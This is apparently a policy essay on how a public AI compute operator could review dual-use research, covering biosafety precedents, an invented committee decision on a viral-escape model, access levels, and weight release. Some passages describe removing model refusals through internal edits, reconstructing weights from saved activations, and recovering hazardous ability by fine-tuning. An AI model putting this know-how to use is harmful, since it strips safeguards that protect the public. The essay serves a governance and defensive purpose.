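US funders suspended 40 projects in 2025 because they might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the other projects studied antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

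The 40 suspensions followed a presidential order, so they are weak evidence about how well committees work, and they don't show how many dangerous projects local committees had found or missed. If the critics are right about tuberculosis, though, a broad definition applied in a hurry led to the suspension of a lot of research that posed little danger.

NIH stopped taking applications for the most worrying research one day after the 2024 policy took effect, so reviewers can't have handled many of the cases the policy was written for. The national review body in the 2026 policy will publish its recommendations every year, which should eventually show how often it objects.

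It may also audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which investigators declare that their research raises no concern. Such an audit might not find much. In the earlier screening example, auditing a quarter of the unflagged requests would take more than 2,200 hours and find, on average, 0.4 hazardous ones. An audit on this scale is mainly useful as a deterrent. Federal penalties are severe, including up to five years without federal life science funding, whereas an operator can usually only take away computing time.

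Committees can also disagree about what the rules mean. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2023 that an earlier policy on dangerous pathogens didn't explain when an outcome was "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could interpret the phrase differently and fail to refer research that needed review. The 2024 policy kept the phrase. The 2026 policy is a little clearer. Under it, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely don't count.

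Scientists still criticized the policy. According to Huxiu, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, worries that it could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

The White House may check whether funding agencies apply the 2026 policy consistently, but nobody has to check whether local committees do. A sponsor could easily test this by sending the same ten invented projects to several committees and comparing their answers. An operator setting up a new committee could run the same test in the committee's first month by splitting its members into two groups that don't confer.

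Universities have had to work quickly. NIH told its grantees on June 18, 2025 to search their research for dangerous gain-of-function projects. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its faculty until June 25 to complete a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee's staff if they thought their work might qualify. The 2026 policy adds annual training, record-keeping and a designated official who certifies applications. It is inconsistent about which institutions must set up a review entity. One passage requires it only of institutions whose research has the potential for dangerous gain-of-function, and another requires it of every institution with any federal life science funding. A small college with one harmless federal microbiology grant would need a review entity only under the second passage.

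Neither policy estimates the hours or money involved. The American Society for Microbiology is more worried about lost research. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, rather than risk banning work that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

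### Where AI models differ from pathogens

For years, reviewers in biology could start from a list. Under the 2024 policy, an investigator looked up the pathogen, then the kind of experiment, and mostly needed judgment only if both matched. An operator has no equivalent list of dangerous models, and one would be hard to keep accurate. A model that stands out in January may be ordinary by summer. A stored virus doesn't become more capable during a review, but a modest model can become more useful when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to other software.

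Oversight of biology research is now moving away from lists too. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the 2026 change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the research's possible consequences. This should catch dangerous work on a pathogen that nobody thought to list. But given the complaints about vague wording, an operator has reason to keep its screening questions factual and leave the "non-trivial likelihood" test to the committee.

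Local committees also know things that an operator doesn't. Members of a biosafety committee can check in person whether the freezer is locked, and they may remember whether the biologist's last project was meticulous. San Diego's staff may be 2,000 miles away and never meet anyone on the team. However, the operator's machines can record which programs the team runs, while nobody has a comparable record of what happens at a laboratory bench.

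An annual check suits laboratory work, where an experiment can take months, but a trained model can produce thousands of predictions in an afternoon. Conditions on a model therefore need to depend on events, such as the model passing a certain test, as well as on dates.

The rule that researchers must stop and report when a project becomes more dangerous works equally well for models. The 2024 policy also expected committee members to understand that classifying research as risky doesn't necessarily mean nobody should do it, and this applies to models too. A committee that forgets this will refuse too many requests, and researchers will learn to describe their projects in blander terms.

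### A committee for Request A

The committee below is invented. It has five voting members:

- a virologist who studies how viruses escape immunity
- a computational biologist who has trained protein models
- a biosecurity specialist who has worked on the misuse of research
- a vaccine developer or public health official who can judge the benefits
- a member of the public with no tie to the operator or the universities it serves

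One of the operator's engineers attends without a vote, to explain what the machines can restrict and record. Unlike the Ethics Advisory Board proposed for NAIRR, this committee makes the decision itself, on grounds the sponsor has approved. It meets by video when a case comes in.

The conflict-of-interest rule is broader than the one for biosafety committees. Members step aside if they work for the applicant's institution, have published with the applicant in the past three years, compete with the project, or would gain financially from approval or refusal. In a small field this may exclude most of the available virologists, so the operator needs two or three alternates for each scientific seat. An excluded expert can still answer factual questions before leaving.

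The committee asks five questions:

1. What could someone do with this model that they couldn't do with published models and data?
2. What else would that person need before the predictions became a real virus?
3. Who would use the results to protect people, and how soon?
4. Would a safer design answer the scientific question about as well?
5. Can the team and its university keep to the conditions?

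The last three are adapted from the criteria in the 2024 policy for research on the most dangerous pathogens. The first two are needed because the committee has to estimate how much further a model is from causing harm than a pathogen is.

Suppose the biologist plans to train on public sequences plus a partner laboratory's unpublished measurements of how much each mutation weakens the effect of antibodies. The computational biologist on the committee thinks these measurements would make the model clearly better than published ones, so the answer to the first question is that it would add something. The virologist adds that many mutations that help a virus escape antibodies also make it spread less well, and that anyone misusing the predictions would still need a laboratory and a lot of skill. The biosecurity specialist is less reassured, because a second model that predicts how well a virus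 spreads would remove part of that obstacle.

The committee then looks for a safer design. The biologist could predict only which regions of the protein are likely to change, but the vaccine developer says that manufacturers need the specific mutations. The computational biologist suggests that the team first train the model on sequences from before a certain date and see whether it predicts variants that appeared later. This would test the model without producing new predictions about future viruses.

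The committee approves the project on these conditions:

- The team receives half of its computing time for the test on past variants, and the committee reads the results before releasing the rest.
- The model and its predictions stay on the operator's machine, where only named team members can use them.
- The team returns to the committee before predicting how well a virus spreads or how severe an illness it causes.
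- If the model finds mutations that would defeat every current vaccine, the biologist pauses that part of the work and tells the operator within two working days.
- The team agrees in advance which vaccine makers and health officials will receive useful findings.
- The approval expires after 12 months, and publishing the weights needs a separate decision.

The first condition adds very little work for the biologist, since any careful team would test its model on past variants anyway. The second is a secrecy condition, and the operator should already have NSF's agreement to conditions of that kind.

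A reasonable time limit is 15 working days from when the application is complete, with one extension of 10 working days if the committee explains why it needs more time. This fits within the three months that NAIRR applicants already wait. If the committee misses the deadline, the operator's director should have to decide within five working days and report the missed deadline to the sponsor, so that the biologist's project is neither approved nor rejected by default.

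During an outbreak, 15 working days may be too long. The chair and one scientific member could then approve the test on past variants within three days, much as NIH's draft would let a few members approve lower-risk experiments. The whole committee would still decide on the rest.

The biologist should receive written reasons whatever the result. This letter is also invented:

> The committee approves your project in two stages. Your partner's measurements would probably make the model better than any published one at predicting vaccine escape. We think there is a small but real chance this would help someone who already knows how to modify viruses. We expect the benefit to vaccine makers to outweigh this risk, provided the model stays within your team for now. Four members voted for approval. The fifth would have refused the second stage because the measurements might leak. We would relax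 the conditions if another group published a similarly accurate model. Instructions for appealing are attached.

The sentence about relaxing the conditions is the most useful to the biologist because it gives the team something specific to watch for. The operator can publish a shorter version without the technical details so that the next virologist who applies knows roughly what to expect.

### Home institution, operator or national panel

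Three kinds of committee could have made this decision.

| | Home-institution committee | Operator committee | National panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows best | The scientist and the laboratory | The machines and similar requests | Threats, and what other operators have decided |
| Main weakness | Seldom sees a project like this | Knows little about the team | Slow and far from the project |
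| Possible bias | The university wants the grant and the publications | The operator wants satisfied users and no scandals | Officials may prefer whatever is safest politically |
| What it can enforce | Can discipline staff and stop laboratory work | Can limit or end access | Can act through funding conditions |

The home institution has the strongest case for reviewing the laboratory part of the work, because it employs the biologist, already has a biosafety committee and should soon have a review entity. But it would get very little practice with AI models. Suppose an operator like NAIRR refers 20 of its 800 projects to a committee over two and a half years. An operator committee would see about eight a year and could learn from them, while each home committee would see only one if the 20 came from different universities. Small universities might also struggle to find five qualified people.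 The 2024 policy allowed them to use a neighboring institution's committee or a commercial one, which would be sensible for AI models too.

A national panel would help most with consistency. Without one, a biologist whom San Diego refused could try Empire AI or a national laboratory and get a different answer from people with no better information. A panel could also hear from intelligence agencies, as the national review body is supposed to. But 90 days is a long time to wait for computing, and the body isn't responsible for reviewing purely computational projects. Adding them would require machine-learning expertise, which isn't among the fields the 2026 policy names for it.

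The operator committee should probably decide Request A, after giving the home institution a week to send what it knows about the laboratory and any earlier reviews. The national panel would be better used for the few projects where the decision depends on secret information, and for publishing examples that every operator can follow. If the biologist works at UC San Diego, its partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, could choose the committee's members and receive its decision, so that San Diego doesn't judge its own researcher.

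## Choosing how much access to a model to give

The hypothetical committee approved Request A partly because the trained protein model would stay on the operator's machine, where only the team could use it. An operator can make many dual-use requests safer by restricting access in this way. The rule is to give the least access that still allows the research, so the operator needs to know the possible levels of access and what each one allows.

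### Six levels of access

| Level | What research it allows | What the operator can see | Can the operator withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Testing how the model behaves, or using it as a tool | Prompts and answers, if the model runs on its own machines | Yes, immediately |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapting the model to a field, or studying how training changes it | Also the training data and the altered model | Yes, if the altered weights never leave |
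| Remote study of internals | Reading and changing the numbers inside the model as it runs | Also the experiment's code and the values it sends back | Yes, immediately |
| Weights inside a secure site | Almost anything the site's machines and rules permit | Whatever the site records, including files that leave | Yes, unless somebody has taken a copy out |
| Gated weights | Anything the recipient's own machines can run | Who received a copy, and little after that | It can end the permission but can't delete the copies |
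| Public weights | Anything, by anyone | Perhaps the number of downloads | No |

Withdrawing access only affects future use, because researchers keep the outputs they already have. When the model runs on a supplier's machines, the supplier receives the prompts, and the operator may see only how much each project has used the model.

The levels overlap in practice. Someone who can change a model's internal numbers may be able to switch off its refusals without any fine-tuning, so remote study can be riskier than its place in the table suggests. It helps to consider separately where the weights are and what the researcher may do with them. For example, scientists at a secure site may only be allowed to type questions, even though the weights are in the same building.

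The biggest step is from access at a secure site to gated weights, because once users have the weights, the operator can no longer correct a mistake by closing an account. Releasing weights therefore needs a separate decision.

### The Five Safes, from data to models

Official statisticians in Britain created the Five Safes to let researchers use confidential records without exposing the people in them. Most of the NAIRR Task Force's version of this framework also works for models, with some changes.

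| | For data, in the Task Force's plan | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Somebody reviews and approves the research | The review also asks whether the work would make the model more dangerous |
| Safe people | Users need approval, sign security agreements and complete training, and the operator monitors their access | Much the same |
| Safe settings | A central platform manages security | The operator chooses a level of access and decides whether the machine can reach the internet |
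| Safe data | The operator protects records from theft and re-identification | The operator considers what the model could help somebody do |
| Safe outputs | The operator controls and evaluates what leaves | This covers answers, saved internal values and altered weights |

The last two rows change the most during a project. A hospital dataset is about as sensitive at the end as at the start, but a harmless model can become hazardous partway through if somebody trains it on certain material. When assessing a model for any level of access above hosted queries, the operator should also not count the model's refusals as a safeguard, because users at those levels may be able to remove them.

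Outputs are harder to check. A medical data custodian can look through a table for any cell that describes a single patient, but no equally simple test exists for a list of viral mutations or a page of code. An operator can still limit the type and amount of material a team takes out, for example by allowing accuracy scores but not weights.

The NAIRR Task Force's open and secure zones would each have had a single set of rules. NAIRR-Open would have put ease of use first, with a single sign-on and practices taken from existing academic systems. NAIRR-Secure would have consisted of one or more closed environments for material such as health records. A specialized resource provider would have run it and monitored its security.

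The open zone could let users query and remotely study models that anybody can already download. The secure zone would hold unreleased models that could do serious harm, such as the one in Request A. A project might have to move between zones. If a team in the open zone fine-tunes a public model on unpublished data about toxins, the new model belongs in the secure zone.

The plan based the secure zone on legal protections for data, and none of those laws covers a model of viral proteins. San Diego would therefore need its own criterion for putting a model in the zone, and a resource provider willing to host the model.

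### Hosted queries at the National Research Platform

The National Research Platform is a simple example of hosted access. According to UW–Madison's guide for its own researchers, the platform listed ten open models around May 2026. The largest was a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about a trillion parameters (weights). The service is free to researchers and educators at member institutions, but capacity isn't guaranteed, and the list of models changes as better ones come out.

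A researcher signs in with an existing account and joins a group, usually one run by a principal investigator. The platform's administrators then switch on language models for the group, which the guide calls "a one-line toggle". The researcher creates a secret key tied to that group and can then send prompts from a program. If something goes wrong, the administrators could presumably cancel one key or switch off the whole group.

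The platform's limits are meant to divide computing capacity among users. A user can have two requests to Kimi open at once, or 16 to the largest Qwen model, and there is no published daily cap. Someone who sends one request at a time will never reach the limit, regardless of what the requests contain.

Sharing also creates a privacy problem that matters for dual-use work. The platform stores answers and reuses them when another user sends the same prompt to the same model. Another user is unlikely to type a virologist's long question word for word, but short questions do sometimes match. Users can prevent this reuse by adding a secret random string to each request. An operator that hosts sensitive projects should add the string by default, because busy researchers will forget.

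Limiting users to hosted queries also restricts only those who have no other way to run the model. The platform lets researchers use its GPUs for free to run their own models, although its A100 chips require a separate request. A user who finds the hosted service too limiting could load the same open model on those GPUs and alter it. An operator that offers both services therefore has to apply its hazard check to both.

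Argonne National Laboratory opened a similar service in May 2026. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) describes language models and scientific models that run on the laboratory's own computers and are meant for researchers across the country. The scientific models deserve closer scrutiny because a specialized biology model may have no built-in refusals.

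### Remote study at the National Deep Inference Fabric

Commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude let users send and receive text, but not see or change the model's internal computation. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers see and change that computation in large open models. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a document about the project, calls this "structured access" and says researchers can probe and customize a model without taking custody of its weights.

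In the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with NNsight, a free extension of the programming toolkit PyTorch. NNsight records the steps, and the points in the model where each step applies, in a file called an intervention graph. The file goes to NDIF's server, where the model is already loaded. The server runs the model, carries out the steps at the chosen points, and sends back the values the researcher asked to save.

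In one example, the researcher gives a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its internal numbers to 10. This makes the model produce a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The change lasts only for that run, so the next person to use the same copy gets the normal model.

Many people can therefore share one copy, which saves a lot of money. Sharing is also often faster for the researcher. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that, for models with 3 billion parameters or more, running experiments remotely was faster than loading one's own copy, since loading time grows with the model while network delay hardly changes.

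The model's maker keeps some control over who can use it. Before sending an experiment to NDIF, a researcher has to download an outline of the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where the maker decides who may have it. This means NDIF doesn't need to check licenses itself, but the maker's decisions also apply to NDIF's users.

An operator of such a service receives an exact description of every experiment, which is more than most computing centers get, but it may not be able to tell from the description what the experiment is for. An instruction to set three numbers to 10 could be part of a study of honesty or an attempt to remove refusals, and the graph looks much the same in both cases. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could help people exploit a model's weaknesses, and urge users to monitor them.

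NDIF is open now. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the service is free, runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and requires users to have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises models including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and researchers can ask NDIF to load others. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The National Research Platform hosts newer and larger models, but users can only query them.

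### A company's weights inside a national laboratory

NDIF doesn't offer closed models, whose makers keep the weights secret, but Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has one. A contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore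 and Sandia. Their work includes research on plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats.

The site has the weights, but its scientists mostly send queries to a hosted copy from their desktops, much as other people use a chatbot. OpenAI also kept some influence. When it announced the partnership, it said it would carefully review uses in nuclear security. But it can't switch the model off remotely, and would presumably have to send somebody back to Los Alamos to replace it.

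The arrangement is still running. In late 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory marked one year of the partnership and reported that use of the models on Venado had increased.

Venado first served many kinds of science, and Vox reports that moving it to the secure network cut off a number of projects. The laboratory's solution is two new machines, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. Both were still being planned when NNSA (2026) described them in July. An operator that wants a secure zone should set it up beside the open one, because converting a shared machine cuts off every user who can't move to the secure zone with it.

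The Los Alamos case shows that a leading company will give its weights to a site it trusts. It is weaker evidence that a university could get the same deal, because San Diego has no classified network or armed guards, and most of its users have no security clearance.

### When the supplier decides

A public operator can offer only as much access to the strongest closed models as the supplier allows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

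A university security group could reasonably describe itself as such an organization. It is much less clear that San Diego could apply once and then give Mythos to any NAIRR project it approved, since a company that vets organizations probably wants to know who will use the model. Until Anthropic agrees otherwise in writing, an operator should assume that each group has to apply for itself, and should tell the group this before it plans a year of work around Mythos.

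OpenAI's closest recent equivalent was its limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June, based on a single unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The model had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is what the group in Request B wants to study. During those weeks, an operator could have given the model to an academic group only if the government had approved the group as a partner.

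The company also said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. If that process becomes routine, one part of the federal government could pay for researchers' access to models while another restricts it. NSF would be well placed to ask for places on the list for academics.

More models on public infrastructure may soon come with access controls like these. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing to the Genesis Mission consortium.

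There is a good case for leaving the decision to the supplier. The supplier has tested the model, including versions without safeguards, which no outsider has seen. It also sees how customers everywhere use the model, so it may recognize a pattern of misuse that looks innocent to one operator. A single decision by the supplier also applies to every operator.

But the supplier also has an interest in who studies its model and what they find. A supplier that controls access can favor friendly researchers without refusing anyone, by answering their applications faster. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier may also be able to read a critic's prompts months before the paper appears, and could use that time to fix the problem or prepare a rebuttal. Researchers who will need access again may choose topics less likely to reflect badly on the supplier. None of this requires bad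 faith, and it would be very hard to detect from outside.

The supplier knows the model but has no special knowledge of which academics deserve to study it, so it makes sense to divide the decision. The supplier would decide which abilities should be restricted and what security a user must have. The operator would choose among the researchers who meet those conditions, and the supplier could object to a project only by giving a safety reason in writing. A sponsor could ask for these terms when it accepts donated model access. Some companies might then donate less, and the sponsor would have to decide whether independence from suppliers was worth the smaller donations.

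Remote study could also reduce the supplier's control. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer their closed models through a system like NNsight while keeping the weights secret. This is plausible, but the company would have to limit what researchers save.

Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. In the small Llama model, that list often has 4,096 numbers. Someone who saves the input and output of such a step for 4,096 sufficiently different lists can solve for the whole table, and a few pages of text would supply that many lists.

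Copying an entire model this way takes far more data. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters occupies 810 gigabytes. A thief who accepted a rougher copy, at half a byte per weight, would still need to take out about 200 gigabytes. If each project could save one gigabyte a day, that would take more than six months, which would give staff time to notice.

The same cap would also inconvenience honest researchers. The internal values at one point in Llama-3.1-405B take up about 33 kilobytes per token, so a gigabyte holds them for only about 30,000 tokens. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by running their calculations on the server and saving only the results, which NNsight allows.

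### Request B: a company's coding model

Hosted queries are enough for the security group's work. The group doesn't need to fine-tune the model or inspect its internals, so the operator shouldn't offer either kind of access.

The operator should approve the request and start the group on the generally available version of the model. The group first tests whether the safeguards block its work by trying the model on about 20 flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. The model may have learned the published fixes, but that doesn't matter for this test. If the model helps with most of the flaws, the group can continue without special access.

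If the safeguards interfere with the project, the group applies to the supplier for the restricted version. It can now show exactly which tasks failed, and the operator can add a letter confirming that it has reviewed the project. The supplier then decides, so the operator can't promise a result.

The conditions from the screening stage still apply, including the isolated environment for attack code. The program in that environment has to reach the supplier's model, so the operator should allow connections only to the model's address.

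If the supplier refuses, the group could use a strong open model on the operator's machines under the same conditions. An open model may be good enough to find flaws in a particular program, but a study of what an attacker could do with the supplier's model can't go ahead without that model. The group should be free to publish that the refusal ended the study.

### Request C: the inside of an open model

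Suppose the interpretability team wants to study Llama-3.1-405B. Its 810 gigabytes of weights would need at least 11 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or three of the new servers on San Diego's Expanse.

Anybody can rent that much equipment. Assuming a GPU costs $3 an hour, 12 of them cost about $860 a day. A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily afford that, though it is a nuisance for a graduate student. Refusing Request C would therefore prevent very little harm, but it could easily end the project.

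The operator should approve remote study through NDIF, where the team doesn't need three servers to itself. If the team only wants to understand the model, the approval needs no special conditions.

If the team also wants to switch off the model's refusals, the request goes to a specialist, as it would at the screening stage. With remote study, the specialist could let the team send the model dangerous questions while the server calculates how strongly the model leans toward answering and saves only that score. The team would learn whether its method works without anybody collecting the answers.

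This doesn't deal with the method itself. Once the team publishes the method, other people could apply it to their own copies of the model. That hardly matters for a weak model, but for a strong one, the specialist should ask the team before it starts work to agree on how much of the method it will describe.

### The objection from independent research

Many researchers would object to the rule of least access itself, because it requires a team to know in advance what it will need, and teams doing exploratory work usually don't. Someone studying a model's internals often can't tell which numbers matter before looking at many of them. Each request for more access also gives the operator another chance to say no, and critics of a powerful company or agency may get tired of asking.

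There is some evidence that poor access already distorts research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the internals of open models. Among those published since February 2023, about 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25 percent. Much better open models existed by then, and anyone could download them, so the obstacle was probably the cost and difficulty of running them. A service like NDIF may therefore give most researchers more access than they had, even though it is technically a restriction.

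Reproducing results is a more serious problem. If an operator replaces a hosted model partway through a team's experiments, the team can't repeat the early ones, and nobody else can check them. Half of the models on the National Research Platform's list were under evaluation and could change. Researchers with their own copy of the weights don't have this problem. An operator that gives researchers a lower level of access should keep the exact version they used available until other scientists have had time to test the published result, perhaps for a year.

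The objection is strongest for Request C, where the weights are public and the restriction protects almost nothing. If NDIF can't run one of the team's experiments, the operator should give the team the three servers. The objection is weaker for an unreleased model like the one in Request A, because a leak could do real damage and couldn't be reversed. A team using such a model should still be able to ask for the next level of access by describing an experiment that failed at the current one, and the operator should answer within ten working days.

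## Deciding whether to release model weights

An operator may face two decisions about releasing weights. A researcher may want a copy of an existing model, such as a company's coding model or one that an earlier project trained. Or a researcher may train a new model on public machines and want to publish it, as the biologist in Request A probably will.

| | Passing on an existing model | Publishing a new model |
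|---|---|---|
| Who has tested it | Usually the model supplier | Perhaps nobody outside the project |
| Who can refuse | The supplier, through its license, and the operator, by not handing over a copy | The principal investigator, probably the home institution, and the operator if it set a condition in advance |
| Who gets the weights | The researchers who were approved | Everyone |
| What happens if the operator does nothing | The researcher gets no copy from the operator | The team can publish |

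The last row matters most because a team that trained its own model can copy the weights off the system and post them online, while a researcher who wants an existing model has to wait for someone to provide it. Before granting computing time, the operator should therefore decide whether the team may release the weights.

Sharing a model that is already public adds very little danger, so the operator mostly has to check the license. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If the weights are secret, the supplier decides whether to release them. Decisions about new models are harder, because nobody else may have examined them and the rules of the main US program favor publishing.

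### Why a release is permanent

An operator can't recall weights that people have downloaded, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model may also become more dangerous after release, because others can train it further or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the operator tested it.

An operator that withholds weights can still release them later, which is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear. But waiting can also do harm if the model would have helped someone make a vaccine, so a refusal should include a date for reconsidering it.

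### What NAIRR's openness rule requires

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals required all project results to be "open and publishable". Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page reproduces a later version, under which teams are also expected to make all project products publicly available "to the extent possible". The rule is probably still in force, because *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a Granted AI web page for grant applicants, describes much the same rule after San Diego won the operations center award.

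The wording sets different requirements for results and products. The accuracy of the biologist's model is clearly a result. The weights look more like a product, which the team has to release only to the extent possible, though a strict reader could call them a result too.

The meaning of "possible" is also unclear. Uploading a file is nearly always possible, so on a narrow reading only a legal barrier, such as patient privacy or a supplier's license, would excuse a team from releasing its model. On a broader reading, a team may also hold back a model that would be reckless to publish. The drafters were probably thinking of legal barriers, but the words allow either reading.

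Neither version says who decides, so in practice the principal investigator does, by uploading the files or not. This works poorly for a dual-use model because investigators gain citations and reputation from a popular release and may know little about misuse. The pilot's federal program office, which sets its allocation policies, could establish who decides by adding one sentence, such as this invented one: "Release is not possible where the operator finds, on grounds the sponsor has published, that it would create a serious risk of harm."

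The pilot already allowed secrecy for commercial reasons. In its first call, it told investigators who expected commercially valuable intellectual property to work with resource providers that could accommodate it. If a team can use this arrangement to protect a patent, it would be odd not to let it hold back a model that could contribute to an epidemic.

The same call asked applicants where and when they planned to publish. The screening questionnaire also asks about weights, so adding that question to the call would be a small change.

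### Public models that were easier to release

Publicly supported projects have released large models before. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They had trained it on the center's machine. ETH Zurich runs the center, so the developers controlled the computing and had no separate operator to ask.

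Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has published its OLMo language models since February 2024, along with the training data and code. In August 2025, NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million to Ai2 to build open models for science. The sponsors had in effect approved of openness before Ai2 trained the models they were funding.

Both projects planned from the start to publish their models, and each released a general language model when strong open ones already existed. They are good precedents for spending public money on open models, but weaker ones for Request A, whose model specializes in predicting something hazardous.

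### Six steps before a release

An operator can handle a request to release weights in this order:

1. Test what dangerous things the model can do, both as it is and after further training.
2. Compare the results with models that anybody can already download.
3. Consider training a version without the hazardous data.
4. Choose who may have the weights, and on what terms.
5. Find and secure every copy.
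6. Write down the reasons for the decision and what would change it.

Most releases need only a few minutes on the first two steps. A crop-pest model, for example, has no dangerous abilities to test for, so the operator can record that and let the team publish.

### Testing the model and what others could make of it

Testing only the finished model can be badly misleading, as research on Evo 2 shows. Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute, a California nonprofit. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers trained it without sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants.

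*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this worked. It measured how well Evo 2 could represent the genetic sequences of human viruses, predict the effects of mutations, and predict how deadly a virus would be. The mutation test compared the model's ranking with laboratory measurements, using a score on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2 scored 0.034, which alone would suggest that the missing data had made the model nearly useless for this purpose.

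Wei and colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on viral data, and the score rose to 0.164. That is still low, but it approached the score of a protein model whose training data included viruses. The extra training took about 29 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost roughly $90 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for Request C.

How easily the model recovered depended on what the new data covered. When Wei and colleagues held back one virus species and trained on its close relatives, the model learned to represent the missing species in less than one GPU hour. When they held back a broader group, the model improved only somewhat in one case and hardly at all in another. They also found that a simple statistical method could extract usable information about mutations from the original model's internal values without retraining.

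Operators should therefore include further training in their tests and examine the model's internals. They should spend at least as much on computing as a plausible wrongdoer could. On this evidence, even $100 of computing would reveal a good deal, though specialists' time will cost far more than the GPUs.

The test creates a hazard because the retrained model may be more dangerous than the one under review. The testers should work in the operator's secure zone, delete the altered versions afterwards, and report scores without explaining how to reproduce them. San Diego's computing staff shouldn't design these tests. They could ask a national AI security institute or outside biosecurity specialists to do it, ideally people with no stake in the project.

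### Comparing the model with what is already public

Even a worrying score may not justify withholding a model if people can already download an equally capable one. Moonshot made such a comparison before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The company said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

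According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot argues that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is lenient because the supplier of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, so a strong closed model doesn't give everyone the same ability without supervision. An operator should instead compare a model with other open models.

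Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws makes this possible for K3.1 Pro. Constantin gives four scores:

| Model | Tasks solved | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without removing hacking data | 90.5% | Not released |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Public |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Public |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | Public |

The version with the hacking data would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version scored below it. On this test, removing the data kept the release from raising the level of openly available hacking skill.

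A comparison like this can go wrong if the operator accepts "about the same" as good enough. Each release could then be slightly more capable than the last, and after ten of them the public models would be much more dangerous although nobody had approved a large step. The operator also needs to consider the cost of running the model, because a small model that matches a huge one, such as K3.1 Pro with its roughly 3 trillion parameters, gives the same ability to people who could never have run the huge one.

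Timing affects the comparison too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Withholding a general-purpose model may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by only a few months. That delay is valuable if software makers use it to fix flaws, but achieves little otherwise. The estimate doesn't cover a specialized model like Request A's, which depends on measurements that no other group has.

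### Removing hazardous training data

Moonshot found that its model's hacking skill came from security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks. This lowered the score from 90.5 to 81 percent, so the model failed twice as many tasks. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier considers 81 percent high for a model that anyone can download, and that seems right. Coding and hacking take many of the same skills, so a developer can't remove all of a model's hacking skill and keep its coding ability.

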